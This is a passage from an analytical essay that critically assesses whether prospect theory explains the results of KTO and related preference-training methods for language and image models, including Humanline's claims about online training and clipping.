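The concave curve lowered KTO's scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K, 9.4 on BBH and 5.1 on AlpacaEval 2, but raised its TyDi QA score by 5.4. The GSM8K drop is only just outside the margin of error if the test used 200 questions, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single score. With DPO's curve, KTO scored within 2.5 points of DPO on every benchmark, and its average lead over DPO shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3. In this comparison, KTO's advantage came almost entirely from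 the shape of the curve rather than from splitting up the pairs. The shared learning rate was DPO's default, so it probably didn't put the concave version at a disadvantage.

The experiment is good evidence that the S-curve helped, but it doesn't show why. Prospect theory uses the flat lower end of the curve to explain why people gamble rather than accept a sure loss. During training, that flat end also reduces the influence of answers that the model gets badly wrong. Replacing the curve changes both the implied psychology and the weighting of examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

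With a linear value function, the model's BBH score fell to 6.1, from 46.3 before preference training, yet its AlpacaEval 2 score stayed above those of both DPO and the concave version. MMLU fell by only 1.3 points. The model evidently kept its knowledge and could still write answers that GPT-4 rated well. Most BBH tasks have a fixed set of possible answers, so guessing would score well above 6 per cent. The model may have stopped giving its answers in the form that exact-match scoring requires.

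Straightening the curve also changes much more than the attitude to risk. The slope of a line is the same everywhere, so the gradient for one example becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y) = d(y)\,\lambda_y\,c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where c is the slope and d(y) is −1 for a good answer and +1 for a bad one. The reference point and the reference model have both dropped out. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the good answers and the reverse on the bad ones. A bad answer gets the same downward push however unlikely it has become, and the loss has no lower limit. One would expect such training to go wrong whatever people's attitude to risk, so the collapse on BBH isn't evidence for prospect theory.

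When KTO's β is 0.01, an example 100 nats from the reference point still gets 79 per cent of the maximum gradient weight, and someone with this value function would be almost indifferent to risk for stakes of 40 nats. Yet KTO scored 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BBH with this setting, against 42.0 and 6.1 with a linear value function. The two versions also differ in the size of their gradients, but RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels such differences. KTO therefore seems to need a value function that flattens eventually, but not one that implies noticeable caution about moderate gains.

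The recommended values of β also fit poorly with its description as a degree of risk aversion. For training on UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.05 for Llama-3 8B after SFT, 0.25 for Llama-3 8B Instruct and 0.50 for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct without further SFT. If β measured the raters' attitude to risk, it should be the same in all three cases, because the feedback came from the same source. Instead it varies tenfold with the model and its earlier training. β might vary because it converts each model's nats into a common scale of human value, but nobody has shown that such a scale exists.

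### The same curves in image models

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapted KTO to image generators that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Computing the probability of a finished picture is impractical, so the paper's method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the loss to individual steps.

They compared three value functions:

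- log σ(x), which is concave and which they call loss-averse;
- σ(x), the S-curve from KTO;
- −log σ(−x), which is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as gains grow, and which they call risk-seeking.

One comparison used Stable Diffusion v1-5 and 3,500 prompts. The S-curve had the highest average score from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. This agrees with the Zephyr result, though the judge was again a model.

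The other comparison was a miniature experiment in which each "image" was a point on a plane. Li and colleagues first trained small models on points scattered around (0.5, 0.8). They then fine-tuned them on good points centred on (0.3, 0.8) and bad points centred on (0.3, 0.6), and drew 3,500 new points from each model. With the concave curve, the model avoided the bad points so strongly that it also missed the good ones. With the convex curve, it behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning and still produced some bad points. The S-curve gave the best balance between producing good points and avoiding bad ones.

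Two probability distributions supplied all the labels in the miniature experiment, so the S-curve can't have won by matching the psychology of human raters. The good and bad points also overlapped. Each group had a standard deviation of 0.1 and their centres were 0.2 apart, so about one point in six lay nearer the other group's centre. Similar points therefore often had opposite labels.

Li and colleagues attribute the S-curve's advantage to its effect on training. The curve reduces the update when the reward is very high or very low, which they say makes it more robust to noisy and contradictory preferences. They adopt the reference point from prospect theory but say it is unclear whether the theory's other assumptions apply, and they call the choice of utility function an open question.

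Human judges also preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of Diffusion-DPO, the equivalent of DPO for image models, 69 per cent of the time in a user study that collected 300 responses in all. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve, however, because Diffusion-DPO was a separately released model trained on pairs. Diffusion-KTO also drew 80 per cent of its training examples from images that people had preferred at least once, although about three-quarters of the images in the data had never been preferred. Li and colleagues chose the 80 per cent share, which puts far more emphasis on gains than on losses, because it gave the best PickScore.

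### Where KTO departs from prospect theory

| | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an outcome | Money that a person wins or loses | A ratio of two models' probabilities, which the rater never sees |
| Source of the parameters | Each person's own choices | Benchmark scores |
| Slope for losses | 2.25 times the slope for gains, at the median | The same as for gains, by default |
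| Far from the reference point | The curve keeps rising and falling without limit | The curve becomes flat |
| Probabilities | People distort them | No equivalent |
| Differences between people | Separate parameters for each person | One curve for everyone |

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences. They write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and that the name "human-aware" isn't a claim that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour. They leave it to future research to determine which value functions and reference points describe how people perceive language, and how these vary between individuals. Liu and colleagues likewise accept that prospect theory isn't guaranteed to extend to generative models, but they adopt it anyway because their main aim is to improve training.

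These are reasonable positions for designers, but they weaken the causal claim. If KTO's value function probably isn't the one people have for text, it is hard to attribute KTO's success to a match with human psychology. At most, the two functions might share a general feature, such as diminishing sensitivity.

Even that feature depends on the unit. Ethayarajh and colleagues measure outcomes in nats because language models learn by predicting the next token, and nats are the natural unit for that task. This is a reason based on how models learn, and raters have no more experience of nats than of probability ratios. Suppose the outcome is instead the ratio q between the two models' probabilities for an answer. With the reference point at zero nats, KTO's value function becomes

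$$\sigma(\beta \log q) = \frac{q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}$$

For any β up to 1, this curve is concave everywhere. At β = 0.1, raising q from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.010 to the value, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 subtracts 0.017. Someone who thought in probability ratios and had this value function would be cautious about both gains and losses. The S-shape that supposedly reflects human psychology appears only when the value is plotted against the logarithm of q.

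Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a HALO's value function needn't be concave for gains because the implied reward is already a logarithm. They add that a minority of people avoid risk for both gains and losses. Both points help to justify a broad definition, but calling a loss human-aware explains less as the definition allows more shapes.

The KTO paper leaves out probability weighting because people never see a model's full distribution over answers. But people don't see an answer's implied reward either, or the KL divergence that serves as the reference point, so the same argument would exclude those too.

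### How firm is loss aversion?

KTO has no loss aversion by default, so doubts about loss aversion in people don't undermine its results. Those doubts matter more for the wider claim about DPO and PPO-clip, because Ethayarajh and colleagues say the value functions implied by HALOs share loss aversion with the human value function. Gong and colleagues describe unequal treatment of gains and losses as part of what makes a loss function a HALO, though the definition doesn't require it.

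On average, people give losses more weight than gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. This mean is somewhat below the 1992 median of 2.25 but well above 1, the value for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares it with the results of two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The other covered 17 studies of financial gambles and put it at 1.31.

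Averages can hide large differences between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, offered 1,000 people from a representative sample of Americans a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, and a loss-averse person should refuse it. Sixty per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh.

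A longer series of choices gave similar results. In three measurements on representative samples, between 47 and 57 per cent of people were loss-tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains. Among students, the figure was 16 to 32 per cent. The 1992 estimate came from 25 graduate students, so it may be a poor guide to the people who click a thumbs-down button. Chapman and colleagues don't regard their findings as a challenge to the key insights of prospect theory, because people still treat gains and losses differently, though some give more weight to losses and others to gains.

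Loss aversion also depends on the situation. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) changed the range of gains and losses that people saw while choosing. Across four experiments, they produced loss aversion, equal weighting of gains and losses, and the reverse of loss aversion. If the same is true of judging text, a rater's sensitivity to bad answers would depend on which answers they had been reading, and no fixed weight could capture it.

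The dispute is partly about how to define loss aversion. In one experiment that sceptics cite, 78 per cent of people turned down an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52 per cent did so when the stake was 10 shekels. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* replies that refusing such a bet amounts to loss aversion only in the 1979 version of the theory. In the 1992 version, the choice also depends on how people weigh the probabilities.

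KTO keeps the S-shape rather than loss aversion, and a recent replication gives the S-shape some support. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84 per cent of people avoided risk for gains and 56 per cent did so for losses. The difference is in the direction Tversky and Kahneman found, but more than half still avoided risk for losses.

KTO's recommended weights support prospect theory only if someone first measures the raters' loss aversion and uses it to predict which weights will work. The recommended weights slightly favour gains, and one could argue that this suits the loss-tolerant half of the population. But if heavier weights on bad answers had done best, one could have argued equally well that they suit the loss-averse half.

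### Measuring how people value text

No one seems to have published a measurement of a value function for text written by language models. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable to infer biases in people's perception over very large sets of possible outputs. This makes it very difficult to measure how people perceive the probabilities of answers, but measuring a value function requires choices among only a few answers. Researchers could ask people to choose between a middling answer and a coin toss between a good answer and a poor one. They could then vary the answers people read beforehand to see whether the reference point moves.

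Other fields have come closer. *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation* (2020) builds a recommender system with a value function, a probability-weighting function and a reference point for each user, then removes each part in turn to see what it contributes. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) cites research on how reference points affect people's satisfaction with a search engine. Search is more like KTO's setting than recommendation is, but satisfaction with a search isn't the same as the value of a single answer.

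Research on reinforcement learning offers an example of stronger evidence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of two theories about how people choose between recorded stretches of behaviour, such as two routes taken by a vehicle. The usual theory is that people prefer the stretch that earns more reward. The alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, meaning that its decisions are closer to the best possible ones. Regret predicted people's choices better, and training based on it recovered their goals more accurately. The regret model therefore passed a test on people as well as a test on the trained system, while KTO has passed only a test on the trained system.

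Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also brought people's choices closer to a chosen theory by training them and, in some settings, just by changing the question. A value function measured with one question therefore might not describe how the same people choose when they press a feedback button.

### An explanation without psychology

KTO's curve is bounded, so no single example can keep pushing the model indefinitely. This alone explains most of the results above. A straight line should fail because it is unbounded, while a nearly straight curve with flat ends should work, as KTO did at β = 0.01. The S-curve should beat a concave one when many labels are wrong or contradictory, whether or not people supplied the labels.

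Nishimori and colleagues reached the same S-curve from the theory of noisy labels, without using psychology. That theory doesn't require a smooth S-curve. A straight slope with flat ends is also bounded and meets the theory's symmetry condition, although its sensitivity doesn't decline gradually.

People also played little part in the experiment that gave KTO its largest lead over DPO. An AI model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and GSM8K checks only whether the final answer is correct. *Step-KTO* and Nechnech and colleagues go further by applying KTO's value function to labels from answer checks and software tests. Defenders of the psychological account could say that an AI rater picks up human biases from human writing. Liu and colleagues found that their own prospect-theoretic changes helped with mathematics, and suggest that this may be because reasoning is expressed in language, "a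 human abstraction". Both explanations are hard to test because neither predicts when a value function based on human psychology should fail to help.

Boundedness can't fully explain KTO's results. BCO learns from the same good-or-bad labels as KTO but uses the concave curve, and it generally did better than KTO in the experiments by Jung and colleagues. Ma and colleagues credit BCO's loss with preserving informative gradients across samples, which a bounded curve fails to do at its flat ends. The two methods differ in other ways too, but BCO's results suggest that flat ends help with some data and settings and hurt with others. A trade-off between ignoring wrong labels and learning from hard examples explains this pattern more easily than a match with human nature does.

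Prospect theory also doesn't supply the property that seems to matter most, a bounded value function. The power curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted never levels off. KTO's value function is bounded only because Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced that curve with a logistic one to keep training stable.

A direct test would be to smooth out the infinite slope at the reference point, which causes the instability, and leave the rest of the 1992 curve intact, including its steeper slope for losses. If a model trained with that curve matched KTO, the psychological explanation would become more plausible. If it did about as badly as the straight line, KTO's success would have more to do with the logistic function than with prospect theory.

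## Can probability weighting explain why online training does better?

Online training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers. It is also slower, because developers must keep sampling and scoring new answers. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues use probability weighting, the half of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, to explain why online training works better.

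### How people weigh probabilities

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, people distort cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least 50 dollars. For gains, the usual formula is

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where a is the true chance of doing at least that well and Ω(a) is the chance a person perceives. There is no distortion when γ is 1, and most people have a γ between 0 and 1. The weight of an outcome is the perceived chance of doing at least that well minus the perceived chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, counting from the worst outcome.

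Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble that has a 20 per cent chance of paying $100, a 60 per cent chance of paying $50 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100. They suppose that a person perceives the 80 per cent chance of winning at least $50 correctly but overestimates the 20 per cent chance of winning $100 as 30 per cent. The $100 prize then has a weight of 0.3, and the $50 prize has a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

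The formula can't produce these figures, because no value of γ raises 0.2 above about 0.26. With γ at 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, the weights are 0.26 for the $100 prize and 0.35 for the $50 prize. So the formula's main effect in this gamble is to reduce the weight on the $50 prize.

### From perceived chances to fresh samples

As in KTO, Liu and colleagues treat an answer's implied reward as the outcome. What a model is worth to a person is then the sum of its answers' values, each multiplied by its perceived weight. Anyone who wants to estimate that sum by sampling should draw answers as often as people think the model produces them. The paper proves a bound on the error from sampling with a different distribution Q:

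$$\big|u_{\omega} - u_{Q}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|v\|_{\infty}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here ω is the perceived distribution, the two u's are the utilities under ω and Q, and ‖v‖ is the value function's largest absolute value. If people perceive a distorted version of the current policy's probabilities, fresh samples from that policy should be fairly close to ω. On average, the implied rewards of good answers are too low when the answers come from a weaker model and too high when they come from a stronger one.

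The proof wrongly assumes that prospect theory's value function, like KTO's, is bounded. The bigger gap is in the step after the bound, where the paper compares online and offline data using only a diagram and a verbal argument, even though the abstract says it proves that online sampling better approximates human perception. The bound also concerns how accurately samples measure the current policy's utility, not how well they improve it.

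Nobody has measured how people distort the probabilities of a model's answers. Liu and colleagues assume that the distortion has the same shape as for money, and that small chances therefore seem larger than they are. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) describes another common formula, by Drazen Prelec, that can make small chances seem smaller with some parameters.

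The online data in the paper's instruction-following experiments were also a selected subset of the policy's samples. For each prompt, the policy generated eight answers, a reward model scored them, and training used only the best and the worst. This selection emphasises extreme outcomes far more than the human weighting function does. The offline data went through nearly the same selection, so the selection can't explain the difference between online and offline training.

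### Does clipping reproduce a human bias?

Liu and colleagues also claim that clipping in PPO and GRPO recovers a perceptual bias. Their derivation uses rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow another. Their rule discards a token if

$$\rho < M\,B, \qquad B \sim \text{Beta}(\gamma, 1)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, M is an upper limit on this ratio and B is a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on the person's γ.

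The proof derives this rule by treating the total probability of answers more extreme than the one under consideration as negligible, on the grounds that nearly all possible answers are nonsensical or irrelevant. But that reason concerns the number of answers, while the formula depends on their probability. For example, if a policy's answers are ranked by implied reward, about half its samples lie above the median answer by definition.

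With this simplification, the weight of a long answer with probability p is roughly p^γ. Sampling in proportion to this weight is the same as raising the temperature, to about 1.6 when γ is 0.61. This gives unlikely answers more weight relative to likelier ones, whether or not their values are extreme, so the approximation loses the emphasis on extreme outcomes that the argument began with.

The rejection rule doesn't produce even this simpler distortion. Suppose the policy and the reference model both give one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Both ratios are 1, so the rule discards the two tokens at the same rate, and the tokens it keeps are still split 0.8 to 0.2. Weighting by p to the power 0.61 would give a split of 0.70 to 0.30. The proof mistakenly raises the reference model's probabilities to the power γ as well, even though it assumes that the reference model generated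 the tokens with its ordinary probabilities.

The last step turns the random threshold into a fixed one. Theorem 4.3 replaces Beta(γ, 1) with a Beta distribution that has two adjustable parameters, and adds a second test for ratios that are too high. As both parameters of each distribution grow without limit, the randomness disappears. Tokens then count only if

$$\varepsilon_P \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \varepsilon_R$$

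Setting the limits to 0.8 and 1.2 gives the usual clipping range. The algebra is correct, but the limits are free choices, so the same construction could give a range of 0.5 to 2. It also requires γ, the parameter that stood for human perception, to go to infinity. With a human γ of 0.61, B would have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30, making it too variable to act as a fixed threshold.

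The theorem also covers only the clipped term in PPO and GRPO. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the unclipped term lets some tokens outside the range affect training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect when the current policy has just generated the data, since every ratio is then 1. Clipping therefore can't explain the success of strictly online training.

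### Two changes to the training loop

The practical proposal is simpler than the theory. Liu and colleagues make a "humanline" variant of DPO, KTO or GRPO with two changes:

- Every k steps, they copy the policy's weights into the reference model. They do this after computing the loss but before updating the policy, so the reference model stays at least one update behind.
- They clip each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss. Their default limits are −1.5 and 1.5 nats, or ratios of 0.22 and 4.48. GRPO then clips the ratio a second time in the usual way.

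The variants were tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1 and corrected for its preference for longer answers. The humanline runs updated the reference model at every step.

| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
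| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Ordinary online training had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training, and the humanline variants closed that gap without any new samples. Humanline GRPO took about twice as long as offline GRPO but less than a sixth as long as online GRPO.

The result partly depends on the length correction. Before the correction, humanline KTO closed only about a tenth of the gap and humanline DPO about three-fifths, perhaps because their answers were shorter than the online models' answers. When the offline answers came from Gemma-2-9B instead, the uncorrected gap closed almost completely for DPO and entirely for KTO and GRPO.

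The right-hand column offers the most direct evidence on probability weighting. If online samples reflect what the policy produces, but people perceive something different, adding the distortion to online training should help. The distortion added 0.3 points for KTO, 1.9 for DPO and 1.1 for GRPO. Single win rates in these experiments have standard errors of about 1.3 points, so none of these gains is clearly more than noise. Liu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts a small gain, because online samples are already close to human perception. That is consistent, but it leaves little evidence for the theory's most distinctive prediction.

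In mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Sampling 64 times as much data every 64 steps, instead of sampling at every step, made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. Humanline GRPO caught up with the online version within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both solved 59.3 per cent of the MATH500 test problems. With only 500 problems, a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

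This test needed less frequent updates to the reference model. Copying the policy into it at every step made the reward collapse, while any interval from 12 to 24 steps avoided the collapse and still closed the gap. On the instruction-following task, humanline GRPO did equally well with intervals of 1 to 4 steps and worse with longer ones.

### When offline data are good enough

Liu and colleagues stress that humanline training usually matched online training in their experiments, but they do not guarantee that it will. When they trained the larger Gemma-2-27B-Instruct with DPO on answers from Gemma-2-9B, the humanline variant reached a corrected win rate of 67.5, against 66.5 for online training. On answers from Llama-3-8B it reached only 56.3, still better than the 48.6 of ordinary offline DPO.

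They found that the probability the starting model assigns to the answers roughly predicts which data will work. The quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token gave significantly worse results than the rest. In the main Llama experiment, the offline answers came from another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they were close to fresh samples at the start of training. Those results therefore show that humanline training works well with outdated answers, but they are weaker evidence that it can use answers from any source.

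### What updating the reference model does

Liu and colleagues removed each change in turn and found that updating the reference model brought most of the improvement. Without it, results were as poor as with ordinary offline training. Clipping was still necessary to match online training, but the exact limits mattered little. Raising the upper limit from 1.5 nats to 3 nats, which is a ratio of 20, changed humanline DPO's win rate by less than a point. Random rejection, the version closer to the theory of perception, did no better than fixed limits and was less stable.

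These results fit the theory poorly, because the change that matters most doesn't come from probability weighting. Liu and colleagues justify that change by arguing that the standard for judging a policy shifts as the policy improves. This standard is the reference point, which is part of the value function. The weighting function, which was supposed to explain the gap, is the basis for clipping.

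Updating the reference model can't make old answers resemble the policy's own, either. To do that, rejection sampling would have to compare the policy with the model that wrote the answers, but humanline clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself. An answer that the policy would almost never give therefore passes the test if the last few updates haven't changed its probability much.

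A more mundane effect follows from the KTO formula. With k at 1, an answer's implied reward reflects only the latest update, so every example stays near the reference point. In these experiments KTO's β was 0.25. At that setting, an answer 20 nats above a fixed reference point would have 3 per cent of the maximum push on the model, but an answer that the last update moved by 1 nat has 98 per cent. Frequent reference-model updates remove most of the saturation that normally stops KTO from training on answers it has already learned. They also remove the limit on how far the policy can drift from the original model. Together, these effects could explain both the faster learning and the collapse in mathematics.

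If so, humanline KTO loses most of what KTO took from prospect theory, because the curvature of the value function hardly matters when every example lies on its nearly straight middle section. The straight-line version of KTO did badly on reasoning but not on AlpacaEval 2. Liu and colleagues tested their instruction-following models only on AlpacaEval 2, so they could have missed similar damage to reasoning.

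### Explanations from reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues present their explanation for the advantage of online training as complementary to several others from earlier research. One is that fresh samples cover the answers the policy is now likely to give, including new mistakes that are missing from a fixed dataset. Another is that online methods emphasize producing good answers more than telling good answers from bad ones. A third is that online training searches a simpler set of policies.

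Coverage explains the findings on data quality well, since answers that are likely under the starting model cover the region where the policy begins. It also predicts that fresh data should matter most when the best policy is far from the reference model, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes online sampling as crucial in that case. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that fixed comparisons can hide errors in how the policy ranks answers, and that online preference training exposes them.

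RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives another account, in which sampling from the policy itself biases reinforcement learning towards solutions that change the policy little, as measured by KL divergence. None of these accounts assumes anything about how people perceive probability, so they apply to mathematics as naturally as to conversation.

Research on stale data (answers generated by an earlier version of the policy) comes closest to testing the humanline changes. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates between rounds of sampling rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that staler data caused more clipping and less stable training. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, staleness alone pushed many tokens outside the clipping range and slowed learning substantially. A more recent reference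 model keeps the ratios closer to 1, so fewer tokens lose their influence, which would help GRPO even if human perception plays no role.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) went much further than a factor of 64. They sampled new answers only four times in 4,096 updates, and throughout each of the four stages they compared the policy with the model that had generated that stage's answers. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO ignored more and more tokens and levelled off at a low accuracy. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned well at first, then collapsed.

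Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring answers. Once training had made one token in such an answer extremely unlikely, GRPO kept updating the tokens after it, even though the policy would now hardly ever reach them. Removing only the unlikely tokens from the update didn't help, but removing the tokens that followed did. Their method drops the whole answer. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models in mathematics and cut training time by a factor of 1.5 on average.

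This is strong evidence that stale data can work without the main humanline change, since the comparison model stayed fixed for 1,024 updates at a time. Perception could still play a role in judging conversation, which Tian and colleagues didn't test. But they identified the harmful updates and confirmed the diagnosis by removing them, while the humanline theory's proposed cause has had no comparable test.

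### Replication and use

Liu and colleagues published *Humanline* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The main claim of wider use comes from Ethayarajh, who thinks the Chinese model GLM-5 combined online and humanline alignment. Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, reported his view in its article *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*.

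The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar method. Its developers trained on answers from slightly older versions of the model, updated the sampling model at regular intervals and ignored tokens whose probability ratio fell outside a two-sided range. But they explain the clipping as a way to prevent instability, compare it with an earlier technique called IcePop and don't cite *Humanline*. They also measure the ratio against the probabilities recorded when the model generated the answer. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of clipping and gives the same reason, to keep training stable.
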